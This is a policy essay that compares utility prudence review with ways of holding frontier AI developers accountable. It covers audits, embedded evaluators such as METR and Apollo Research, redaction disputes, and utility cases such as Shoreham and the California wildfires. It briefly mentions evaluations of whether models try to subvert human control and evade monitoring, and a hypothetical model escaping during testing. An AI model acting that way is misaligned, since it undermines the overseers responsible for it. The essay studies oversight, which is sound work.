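A utility cooperates mainly because it is asking for money, and the commission can reject any cost the company will not explain. KU had more than eight years of fuel revenue at stake by the time its hearings began. Utilities also keep their books under a uniform system of accounts, so an outsider can find what a company spent on a plant and compare it with what others spent.

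An AI developer loses no revenue by staying silent about a release decision, and outsiders may never learn enough to challenge the decision. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but a plaintiff needs some facts before suing. California accuses OpenAI of withholding information about the attack on Hugging Face.

Governments could require developers to open their files to win public contracts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that public agencies build audit requirements into their purchasing, with especially strong ones for AI systems used in fields such as defense and health. It also recommends that governments require explicit insurance for AI risks in such contracts. Developers would be under less pressure than utilities are, because they could decide to do without government customers.

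### Records, incident reports and whistleblowers

A reviewer of a past decision would look first for documents written at the time. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release new frontier models. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law does not require a record of how managers reached the decision. A legislature could ask for a dated memo of a few pages before each major release, which would cost almost nothing compared with training the model. The memo would list the test results, the alternatives managers considered, and any objections from staff.

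Reviewers can use incident reports to identify which decisions deserve attention, but the reports arrive after something has gone wrong, and California's rules exclude many near misses. The reports also contain little about a decision unless the law requires them to include who made it and why.

Employees may know much more. SB 53 protects staff who work on these risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* prohibits retaliation and acknowledges that employees may go to government agencies, including California's attorney general. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in AI, called this the most comprehensive public commitment from any frontier company, at a time when xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published their policies.

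Whistleblowers are an uneven source of evidence. Most employees see only part of a decision and risk their careers by reporting it, so they are likely to come forward only when something alarms them. If a team carelessly skipped a test and no one on it thought the test mattered, no one would report it.

### What an auditor would see

Regular audits would take place whether or not anyone had raised a concern. Brundage and colleagues propose that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and compare its practices with its own policies, the applicable rules and the industry's best practice. They would also carry out reviews after events such as a serious incident or a new release.

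The proposal has four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it for frontier AI generally. They suggest AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on what the company told them. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is technically feasible yet.

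The most useful part of the proposal for a prudence review is the access it would give auditors to governance records and staff interviews, the best sources for learning who knew about a bad test result and what they did about it. An audit has a somewhat different purpose from a prudence review, because a company could have good practices in general and still make one reckless decision. But auditors could assemble the file, and a public reviewer could then judge the decision.

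An auditor who depends on a company's fees has a reason to be lenient, which is a familiar weakness of auditing. Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, and a public body to oversee the auditors. They also urge work on other ways to pay for audits. Several of them belong to organizations that already evaluate AI companies and could gain business from the proposal, although that doesn't make it wrong.

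### The evaluators now inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to give outside evaluators internal access. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team has access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published a month later, names four outside assessors: METR, the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models.

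The six METR researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic cannot veto publication and can demand redactions only in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These details come from a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026).

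Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the OpenAI arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the others.

| Evaluator | Scope | Publication and its limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Publishes its own assessments; Anthropic can redact fixed categories |
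| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice; six people for four months | Two public reports; OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not because a finding is unfavorable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitoring may follow | Publishes independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
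| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests; six weeks from early December | Controls its report, subject to redactions; nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It is not accepting payment. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, and Mowshowitz argues that the pilot breaks this promise but is still welcome. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers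 worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many safety researchers similarly disappointed.

For prudence review, the scope of an assessment matters more than its label. OpenAI's assessors are studying models, tests and monitors, and none of them has the job of finding out why managers approved a release. That would be hard anyway, because Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a warning, and no document confirmed it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to attest to it, though Apollo could say that OpenAI had declined. In Kentucky, by contrast, the company's former president had to testify at a hearing that the company's opponents attended.

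METR's role at Anthropic comes closer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes a pledge by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that embedded evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments" and report incidents. But Gyges concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges argues that it is too small for the job and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. The last point seems the most serious, because Anthropic likens the arrangement to bank examiners who work inside large banks, and a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

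### What the evaluators have found, and what readers can see

METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that it did not adequately support this claim. For instance, Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no."

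METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after Claude Opus 4.6 was released, including the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in a key field. A prudence reviewer would have to set that later evidence aside. METR wrote that on the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Anthropic might still have had better evidence that it left out of the report.

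METR's evaluators later disagreed with Anthropic about whether its models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An outsider without access to confidential data would have found it very hard to make that argument.

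On the same day, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was able to list which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

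Redactions had mattered less before the October assessment. METR judged those in Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report to be justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which studied four developers, stated that the developers had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the text noted. The October assessment covered a more commercially sensitive subject, which probably explains much of the difference. But this also suggests that the public will get the least information about the areas where progress is fastest.

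Anthropic declined, on commercial grounds, to give the full version even to Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on December 4 that commercial secrecy was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by December 11. Utility commissions routinely handle the same conflict by letting the other side's lawyers and experts read confidential documents once they sign a nondisclosure agreement.

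### Secrets, lawyers and careful memos

Developers have better reasons for secrecy than most utilities, because a training method could be worth billions to a competitor, while a utility with a local monopoly has no rival to copy its power plant. Some safety evidence would also help criminals. Every outside reviewer who holds such material is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its accounts for public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake, but they failed. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. Reviewers can reduce the risk by reading the files on the developer's premises, as OpenAI's assessors do.

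That access can also improve security. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

Legal privilege is harder to work around. Companies need honest advice from their lawyers, and a reviewer should not normally read it. But a company that expects a review could involve lawyers in every difficult safety discussion and then claim that the record is privileged. This tactic is risky in a rate case, because a utility that withholds its explanation may fail to justify its spending. A similar rule for AI would let a developer keep its legal advice secret but not rely on a risk analysis that it refused to show. KU's lawsuit also illustrates the risk of delay. OpenAI already faces suits from two states, and it could argue that a review should wait until those suits end.

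A reviewer also has to understand the files. Kentucky's commission called the issues "very complex and highly technical." It found its consultants persuasive on the 1973 contract, but only after hearing the attorney general's experts challenge their work. An AI regulator would probably depend just as heavily on outside experts, and many of the best ones have worked for the developers or hope to. It would need a funded opponent with its own experts and access to the same files, like the attorney general's division in Kentucky, but none of the inside-access arrangements includes one.

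Finally, people write memos differently when they expect someone to review them. Burns and colleagues list more detailed record keeping among the possible side effects of strict prudence review, but more detailed records are not necessarily more candid. Managers might add a paragraph about risks they never really discussed, while engineers might stop putting doubts in writing. Reviewers can limit this by relying on records that staff have little chance to polish, such as dated test logs and the settings of a training run. They should also not treat one worried message as proof of imprudence, since a company with no such messages may have taught its staff to keep quiet.

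### Should developers get the presumption?

In utility cases, the presumption of prudence spares the parties from arguing over thousands of ordinary expenses. It is tolerable because a challenger can compare the company's accounts with others, question its witnesses and hire an expert. Someone who suspects that an AI developer skipped an important test has none of these tools. If the developer were also presumed prudent, the challenger would usually lose before seeing any evidence.

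Dropping the presumption entirely would require a developer to prove that all of its many safety decisions about each model were reasonable, which would take time that its safety staff could spend on the next model. It would also encourage reviewers to treat every missing document as a failure.

It might be better to make developers earn the presumption of prudence. A company would receive it for a particular decision if it had written a dated record at the time, kept the underlying test results, and opened both to a reviewer. An incident, an unexplained departure from its safety framework, or a disagreement with an outside evaluator could then create serious doubt. METR's view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold would create enough doubt that Anthropic would have to show why it had reasonably concluded otherwise, and it might well succeed. A developer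 without a record would have to prove from other evidence that its managers had taken reasonable care.

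## The penalty: what a utility loses, and what an AI developer could be made to lose

When a commission finds that a utility was imprudent, it still has to work out what the imprudence cost. It compares what the company spent with what a prudent company would have spent:

disallowance = actual cost − cost of the prudent course

Suppose a utility spends $3 billion on a plant that prudent managers would have built for $2.6 billion. The commission keeps the extra $400 million out of the rate base. If the allowed return is 10% and the plant depreciates evenly over 40 years, shareholders lose $40 million of return and $10 million of depreciation in the first year, or $50 million before tax. The yearly loss then shrinks because customers would have gradually paid off the $400 million. Over 40 years the losses total about $1.2 billion, with a present value of $400 million at a 10% discount rate.

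Regulators disallow only the costs that the company's imprudence caused. The New York Appellate Division (1987) explained that even a utility that acted unreasonably can avoid a disallowance by proving that its mistakes added no costs.

Causation is easiest to trace when something breaks. Justice Kimball (1999), in *Entergy Gulf States v. Public Serv. Com'n*, reviewed a series of shutdowns at the River Bend nuclear plant in Louisiana between 1991 and 1994. Each time the plant stopped, the company supplied power from elsewhere and charged its customers for it. The commission looked for the root cause of each shutdown and ordered a refund if it was imprudence.

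In one case, a technician testing the electronics for some safety valves moved on to the next channel because he thought he overheard an operator confirm that he could. The operator was talking about something else, and the reactor shut itself down. The company called this "mere human error," but the commission blamed the shutdown partly on managers' earlier decision to remove a second check from the test procedure. A trial judge reversed most of the refunds for the shutdowns, complaining that the commission apparently expected the company to consult "the psychic hotline," but the Louisiana Supreme Court restored them. If an AI developer blamed an escaped model on one engineer's mistake, a reviewer could ask whether managers had removed the check that would have caught it.

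### Shoreham: many mistakes and a rough estimate

In 1965 the Long Island Lighting Company (LILCO) approved a nuclear plant at Shoreham, New York, expecting it to cost $124 million and open in 1973. By the end of 1987 Shoreham had cost more than $5 billion and still had not opened. The state commission had begun a prudence investigation in 1979, and in December 1985 it voted four to three to disallow $1.395 billion. The three dissenters wanted to disallow at least $1.875 billion.

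The Appellate Division's opinion in *Long Island Lighting Co. v. Public Service Com'n of State of N.Y* (Yesawich, 1987) traced the trouble to 1968, when LILCO's vice-president of engineering recommended deferring the project. The board instead ordered a larger reactor, but nobody enlarged the structure around it, so workers later got in one another's way. LILCO hired the engineering firm Stone and Webster on the advice of an executive whose son-in-law represented the firm, and the contract paid the firm's costs plus a fee. LILCO halted the design work in 1971, when it was 55% complete, and construction began in 1973 from unfinished drawings.

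LILCO also ignored a solution that worked. In 1976 a task force took over part of the reactor building and greatly sped up the piping work through careful scheduling and close supervision. LILCO disbanded it that December, and within a month progress was worse than before the task force started. A 1977 survey found that workers spent 21% of their time on direct work, compared with an industry average of 31.5%.

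The clearest mistake involved three emergency diesel generators. LILCO bought them from the only bidder with no nuclear experience, rejecting a qualified manufacturer's bid that was 4.8% higher. The generators arrived in 1976, but LILCO did not test them until 1983. One crankshaft snapped, and inspectors found cracks in the other two machines, including in 23 of 24 pistons.

| What the commission disallowed | Amount | Basis |
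|---|---|---|
| Excess engineering | $140.8 million | 2.9 million hours more than comparable plants |
| Excess construction labor | $399.8 million | 7.6 million hours more than comparable plants |
| Diesel generators | $95.0 million | Estimated cost of repair and replacement |
| Delay | $759.0 million | Half the cost of the delay |
| Total | $1,394.6 million | |

The commission asked LILCO for the cost of each mistake, but LILCO had no reliable figures, so the commission's staff compared Shoreham's hours with those at other nuclear plants. LILCO objected that the plants were too different. It also pointed out that the total had not fallen when the commission dropped some of the findings of imprudence. The court conceded that industry averages were "clumsy vehicles for gauging costs" and that some of the comparisons were unfair to LILCO. It accepted them anyway, largely because only LILCO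 could have supplied anything better. This seems a good rule to copy for AI, since otherwise a developer could escape a penalty by keeping poor records.

The court confirmed the first three items, worth $635.6 million, but sent the largest, $759 million for delay, back to the commission for a proper explanation. The commission had charged LILCO for only half of the delay because local opposition and unusually strict regulators had also held up the plant, but it had never explained why the right share was half. The court noted that LILCO's delays gave opponents time to organize, and that their opposition made LILCO's mismanagement more costly.

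Dividing the blame would be at least as hard when a criminal misuses an AI model, because the criminal, the developer and perhaps a careless victim would all have contributed. A developer probably couldn't escape its share by blaming a supplier. LILCO argued that it had left the generators to Stone and Webster and that the manufacturer had hidden defects, but the court held that a utility cannot hand its duty to a contractor and rely on it blindly. By the same reasoning, hiring an outside firm to test a model would not excuse a developer that ignored how the firm did the work.

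LILCO's customers still paid heavily for Shoreham. Under a 1989 settlement with the governor, LILCO gave up the plant, which never ran commercially, and could recover $4 billion of its investment with a return. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Financial News* put the total at $14 billion over 40 years. According to the New York State Comptroller, LILCO claimed the plant had cost $5.6 billion, which is $1.6 billion more than the investment it could recover. That gap is a little larger than the original disallowance, so shareholders probably did lose about that much.

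### River Bend: one decision and an imaginary plant

A few years before the shutdowns, Gulf States Utilities, which served parts of Louisiana and Texas, incurred a penalty over a single decision in the building of the River Bend plant. The company had suspended the project in 1977 after spending about $350 million. It failed to find a buyer for the plant, and in February 1979 its board voted to restart work. River Bend opened in 1986 at a cost of $4.4 billion, of which Gulf States' 70% share was $3 billion.

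Chief Justice Calogero (1991), in *Gulf States Utilities v. PSC*, reviewed the evidence on that vote. Since 1974, the company had not properly compared the plant's lifetime costs with those of the alternatives. Its crucial demand forecast stopped in 1984, a year before the plant was due to open. The cost of building nuclear plants was rising by about 22% a year, and in 1979 American utilities cancelled eight and started only one, River Bend. Minutes of a 1978 meeting suggested that managers mainly wanted to avoid writing off the money already spent. Seven weeks after the vote, a serious accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania made stricter safety rules likely. A company task force concluded in a memo of a page and a half, plus attachments, that the accident would have little effect on River Bend.

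Gulf States had a reasonable answer to some of this. It had forecast demand growth of 5.9% a year, and industry forecasts at the time were about as high. Calogero accepted that the evidence against the forecast was "less than overwhelming," but found enough evidence overall that the company had decided badly.

The commission's consultants recognized that a bad decision can turn out well by luck, so they also had to show that this one had cost customers money. They supposed Gulf States had cancelled River Bend in 1979 and built a plant that burned lignite, a low-grade coal. This would have cost about $1.6 billion, including the money already spent on River Bend and the other costs of switching. Subtracting that from $3 billion gave a disallowance of $1.4 billion. The company replied that it might not have found enough lignite and could not have finished such a plant in time. The court considered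 only whether the commission had reasonable evidence, and held that it did.

The commission put the damage at $2 billion. It reduced this to $1.4 billion because its consultants thought the company could survive a loss of that size. Louisiana customers were spared only their state's share, about $677 million. The state attorney general argued that the commission should have considered bankruptcy, but the court left that choice to the commission. Burns and colleagues cite studies suggesting that customers could pay more after a bankruptcy than under a smaller penalty.

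Regulators could feel the same reluctance about an AI company whose models run in hospitals and government offices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that can result when a company expects the government to rescue it.

Gulf States also tried to recover part of its loss in other ways. One judge ordered customers to buy power from the disallowed part of the plant at 4.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. Another raised the company's allowed return on equity from 12% to 14%, although some of its investors' extra risk came from the decision to restart River Bend. The Louisiana Supreme Court reversed both orders.

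### How much a state may take

The US Constitution limits the costs a commission can disallow, because it forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. The leading case on that limit is *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (Rehnquist 1989). Duquesne and its partners had planned seven nuclear units in 1967 and cancelled four in 1980. An official investigation found their decisions reasonable and prudent at every stage. But about a month before Duquesne's rate case ended, Pennsylvania passed a law that kept the cost of unused plants out of rates, and the state's highest court held that the company could recover nothing for the cancelled units.

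The US Supreme Court judged that result by its overall effect on the company and upheld it. Kolbe and Tye (1991) quote the Court's figures in *The Duquesne Opinion*. Duquesne's $35 million in the cancelled units was about 1.9% of its rate base, and losing it reduced the company's yearly allowance by 0.4%. Pennsylvania still allowed a return of 16.14% on shareholders' equity. "The Constitution is not designed to arbitrate these economic niceties," Rehnquist wrote (quoted in Los Angeles Times, 1989). But the Court warned that a state would raise serious constitutional questions if it switched arbitrarily between methods so that investors bore the losses on bad investments but were denied the benefit of good ones.

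Kolbe and Tye object that the Court's measures of a "slight" loss count only a fraction of the actual loss, so even a large taking could look small. They also point out that investors can lose a great deal from a disallowance but have no equivalent chance to gain. Investors will therefore want a higher return. If a commission grants it, customers pay in advance for part of any future disallowance.

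The *Duquesne* limit exists because the state sets a utility's prices, so an AI developer would have to rely on more general protections, such as the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The developer might get stronger procedural protections than a utility, though. The Louisiana commissioners did not personally hear all the testimony about River Bend, and their opinion relied heavily on a report by the lawyers and consultants who had argued against the company. The court allowed this partly because setting rates is a legislative task. Courts expect stricter procedures from an agency that punishes. In 2024 the US Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose civil penalties for fraud without offering the accused a jury trial. A federal prudence commission with the power to fine might therefore have to persuade a jury, and jurors are vulnerable to hindsight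 bias.

### With no bill to reduce

The biggest difference from utilities is that no regulator can remove a cost from an AI developer's prices. Even if one could, the usual formula for a disallowance, which subtracts the cost of the prudent course from the actual cost, would not work. Imprudence normally makes a power plant more expensive, but a developer that skips a test or leaves out a safeguard saves money, so the formula would give a negative number.

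Shoreham's generators are the nearest parallel. LILCO saved less than 5% by choosing an inexperienced manufacturer, and the commission could make it pay $95 million because the generators broke. If they had worked, the commission would have had no repair bill to disallow.

A penalty for an AI developer would need another basis. In the invented release decision, the developer that ignored the May test result saved $30 million by not delaying and exposed other people to an extra $60 million of expected harm. A regulator could base the penalty on either figure even if nothing went wrong, whereas a penalty based only on actual harm would be zero for a near miss.

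Six substitutes look plausible:

| Substitute | Who could impose it | Must the developer agree first? | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty scaled to revenue | A regulator or court, under a statute | No | Dangerous work by developers with little revenue |
| Surrender of profits | A court, usually at a government's request | No | Gains that have not become profits |
| Forfeited deposit | A regulator, under a statute or an agreement | Only if the scheme is voluntary | Harm greater than the deposit |
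| Refusal of contract costs | A government agency that buys from the developer | Yes, by signing the contract | Private sales and most fixed-price ones |
| Insurance terms | An insurer | Yes, unless the law requires insurance | Losses that the policy doesn't cover |
| Loss of a liability shield | A regulator or licensed certifier | Yes | Internal use of models |

### Penalties the developer need not accept

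A penalty scaled to revenue is the simplest option, and the EU's AI Act already has one. Its usual maximum is 3%, so a company with yearly revenue of $20 billion could owe $600 million. The new American state laws cap penalties at a few million dollars. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A well-funded laboratory with no products could build a hazardous model and owe almost nothing. A company that earns most of its money from advertising could owe billions over a minor AI project. A penalty set as a percentage of what the developer spent on the model would be closer to a disallowance. The River Bend decision, for example, removed 47% of Gulf States' investment.

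Making a developer surrender its profits has a more obvious logic, because it takes away what the company gained by being careless. California is asking for this in its lawsuit against OpenAI. But it is hard to prove how much of a model's profit came from releasing it in June rather than September. A company that is still losing money may have no profit to surrender, even if the early release won it customers and raised the value of its shares.

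It may be easier to measure what a developer saved than what it earned. The Environmental Protection Agency already estimates how much polluters gained by delaying or avoiding compliance costs. In the invented example, the saving would be about $30 million. Recovering only that amount would leave the developer no worse off than if it had behaved prudently, so it works better as a minimum penalty than as the full penalty.

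A deposit would solve the problem of collecting the money. A developer would deposit money before a major release and lose some or all of it if reviewers later found the release imprudent. American coal companies post similar bonds, which the government can keep if the companies fail to restore the land they mined. Utility regulators sometimes do much the same by letting a company collect revenue that it may later have to refund, as Kentucky's regulators did with fuel charges.

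Developers would contest any forfeit of a deposit, because prudence is a matter of judgment, whereas an outsider can easily see whether a company has filled in a mine. The regulator would also have to decide when to return the money, which would be hard because people often discover a model's dangerous abilities long after its release. If the capital cost 6% a year, a $500 million deposit that earned no interest would cost even a perfectly behaved developer $30 million a year. The largest companies could easily afford this, but it might keep a smaller, more careful competitor out of the market.

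### Government as a customer

Federal purchasing rules already contain a test very similar to prudence review. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a cost is reasonable if it does not exceed what "a prudent person" would incur in a competitive business. The contractor gets no presumption of reasonableness and must justify any specific cost that an official challenges. A developer under this rule has less protection than Kentucky Utilities did.

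The test applies mainly when the government reimburses a contractor's costs. If an agency paid a developer to build a specialized model, and the developer carelessly let an agent wreck the first training run, the agency could refuse to pay for the second. But agencies normally buy ordinary software at a fixed price and never see what it cost to make. Also, the rule is about spending too much, so it would not penalize a contractor that skipped its safety tests and submitted a lower bill. An agency worried about safety would need to write the tests into the contract and refuse payment if the developer skipped them. A developer that disliked those terms could decline the work.

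### What insurance could and couldn't do

Trout lists several ways insurers can make carelessness expensive. They can charge riskier customers more, leave them to pay part of each loss, monitor them, and refuse to insure them or to pay claims after gross negligence. An insurer can raise a developer's premium after a near miss, without waiting for a disaster.

Shareholders bear a disallowance directly, whereas insurance spreads the loss. Insurance therefore carries a risk of moral hazard, meaning that a company may take less care once someone else will pay for its accidents. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Trout thinks they could for frontier AI, but only with help from legislators.

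Trout proposes a narrow legal requirement that major developers insure against the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude, ideally through a single specialized mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would have a reason to object to reckless behavior. Trout would forbid a developer to meet the requirement through a "pure captive," an insurer that it owns itself. This makes sense because the developer would only be moving the risk between its own accounts. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, although it did not pay for the research.

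Even a well-designed insurer would have weaknesses as a prudence reviewer. It would have little financial reason to prevent losses above the policy limit, and a catastrophe could far exceed that limit. Unlike a utility commission, it has little reason to publish its findings. If it refused to pay because the developer had been grossly negligent, the victims could go uncompensated. A legislature could avoid this by requiring the insurer to pay the victims first and then recover the money from the developer.

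### Losing a liability shield

Of these substitutes, the opt-in shield is the closest to the utility bargain. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes a shield that would protect developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, provided they met the standards of a private body licensed by a government commission. That body would audit them once a year.

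A developer could lose this protection in three ways. The shield would not apply if the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and the private body could withdraw it from a developer that broke its standards. The commission could also revoke the private body's own license for negligent oversight, and every developer certified by that body would then lose its shield. Revoking the license is meant to discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, but Ball admits that it is a blunt penalty, and it would punish careful companies along with careless ones.

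The shield's value to developers would depend on the lawsuits it prevented, which is hard to estimate while courts have decided so few cases about general-purpose models. Developers who expected to win most such lawsuits would not worry much about losing the shield. Ball thinks the risk from lawsuits is serious because one unpredictable verdict could set back the whole industry. If developers agree, withdrawing the shield could be a substantial penalty even after a near miss, since it would expose the company to lawsuits over future misuse.

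The proposal leaves important gaps. The shield covers only misuse by customers, so if a developer's own model escaped during internal testing and attacked a stranger, the stranger could sue whether or not the developer was certified. Ball would also leave companies liable under statutes such as consumer protection laws. Both limits seem right, but they mean that losing the shield would add nothing to the penalty for an internal accident itself. Gross negligence is also much worse than ordinary imprudence, so a developer that made one unreasonable decision but otherwise met its certifier's standards would probably keep its protection. A legislature that wanted something closer to prudence review could withdraw the shield for any release that reviewers found unreasonable.

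The harder objection is that the bargain could leave people harmed by misuse without compensation. Utility customers gave up their choice of supplier in return for regulated prices, whereas these victims would give up the right to sue the developer in return for safety audits, which would be little comfort if the audits failed. They could still sue the criminal who misused the model, but he might have no money. A compensation fund paid for by the certified developers would help. Ball cites an estimate that the federal program for people injured by vaccines delivers 85% of its money to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary injury lawsuits.

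## Prudence review of safety decisions: California's utility wildfires

California's wildfire cases are the closest precedent for reviewing an AI developer's safety decisions because they concern danger to the public, whereas most prudence cases concern wasted money. The leading case began in October 2007, when equipment belonging to San Diego Gas & Electric (SDG&E) started three fires. The fires killed two people and destroyed more than 1,300 homes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *San Diego utility customers won't have to foot costs from 2007 wildfires* (2017).

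### Three fires and $379 million

In California, a utility whose equipment starts a fire usually has to pay for the damaged property even if it was careful. The rule comes from a constitutional principle called inverse condemnation, under which the government must compensate owners whose property it damages for a public purpose. Courts have applied the principle to privately owned utilities since 1999.

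SDG&E settled the claims against it. Including legal fees, the fires cost $2.4 billion. Insurers paid $1.1 billion of that, and a cable company and three contractors paid $824 million. In 2015 SDG&E asked the state commission to let it collect $379 million of the rest from customers, or about $1.67 a month from a typical household for six years.

The California Public Utilities Commission rejected SDG&E's application in its *Decision Denying Application* (2017). SDG&E had wanted the commission to ask only whether the company had settled the claims sensibly. The commissioners instead asked whether SDG&E had managed its equipment prudently before each fire, and they required the company to prove that it had.

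The largest of the three, the Witch fire, came from a 14-mile power line in the backcountry. On October 21, during an official warning of extreme fire weather, the line had a fault (a brief short circuit) at 8:53 a.m. Automatic equipment restored the power after ten seconds. A second fault followed at 11:22 a.m., and at 12:23 p.m. a third threw hot particles into the grass. SDG&E did not shut off the line until 3:27 p.m., after a fourth fault.

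In 24 years, the line had faulted more than once on only nine days. SDG&E said its staff were busy with another fire that threatened a major transmission line, but the commission thought a nearby fire should have made them more alert. An engineer could have located the faults in about an hour and a half, but nobody retrieved the data until the next day. SDG&E also said that restoring power automatically was standard industry practice. The commission agreed, but noted that a 2001 field guide had warned that the practice could ignite vegetation. It held that following industry practice is relevant evidence of prudence but does not prove it.

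The Guejito fire started when a power line touched a cable company's wire. State rules required six feet between them, and a survey after the fire measured 3.3 feet. The cable had been there for six years, and SDG&E's inspections had never caught the problem. In the Rice fire, a sycamore branch broke and brought down a line. The tree grew four to six feet a year, and SDG&E had not trimmed it for 29 months. In July an inspector had marked it for trimming within "0-3 months," meaning by mid-October. SDG&E's software treated this as the next trimming cycle, which ran until November, and the branch fell on October 22.

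SDG&E complained that the commission was demanding perfection. The complaint is least convincing for the Guejito fire, because the six-foot rule already existed and anyone could have measured the gap. It is more convincing for the Witch fire. SDG&E said it had never had a fire caused by transmission lines touching each other, and a shutoff would have cut power to rural customers on a very windy day. The commission said only that acting sooner "may have prevented" the fire.

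The burden of proof probably mattered most in the Rice case. SDG&E argued that ordinary trimming would have left the branch in place because it had a hidden defect and was growing away from the line. Witnesses disagreed about which way the branch grew. The commission called the evidence inconclusive, and SDG&E lost because it had to prove its case.

The commission also had to decide whether the winds were too extreme to plan for. SDG&E's expert estimated gusts of 78 to 87 miles per hour where the Witch fire started, while a consumer group's expert estimated 43. The commission preferred the lower figure because that expert had checked his model against measurements from October 2007, which SDG&E's expert had discarded as unreliable. Reviewers of an AI incident would face similar disagreements between experts, and they could give more weight to an analysis that fits the logs from the time.

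SDG&E asked the California Public Utilities Commission to rehear the case. So did the state's two larger private utilities, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) and Southern California Edison, which had the same liability for fires. The commission did not change its decision, and SDG&E went to court. It argued that the state could not hold it liable without fault and then stop it from spreading the cost among its customers.

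Three judges of the California Court of Appeal rejected the argument in *San Diego Gas & Electric v. Public Utilities Commission* (2018). State law required the commission to review the costs, and SDG&E could have passed them on to customers if it had been prudent, whatever its liability to homeowners. The judges also found substantial evidence for the commission's conclusions. The California and US supreme courts declined to hear the case in 2019.

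The two rules SDG&E objected to are more compatible than it suggested. Strict liability ensures that victims get paid, and prudence review then determines whether customers or shareholders bear the cost. Families who lost their homes therefore did not have to wait ten years for the commission to decide whether SDG&E had acted prudently.

### How a certificate changes the review

In November 2018, PG&E's equipment started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E filed for bankruptcy two months later. Legislators worried that investors would stop lending to utilities at reasonable rates, and in July 2019 they passed the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1054* (2019), known as AB 1054. As enacted, it works like this:

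1. A utility writes a wildfire plan covering at least three years, updates it annually, and submits it to a state safety regulator for approval. That regulator is now the Office of Energy Infrastructure Safety, or Energy Safety.
2. Each year the utility applies for a safety certificate. It must show that it has an approved plan and is carrying it out, that its board has a safety committee, and that its executives' pay gives priority to safety. There are three further conditions.
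3. If the utility's equipment starts a fire, victims can still claim against it. Once claims pass $1 billion or the utility's required insurance, whichever is greater, a special fund pays the rest.
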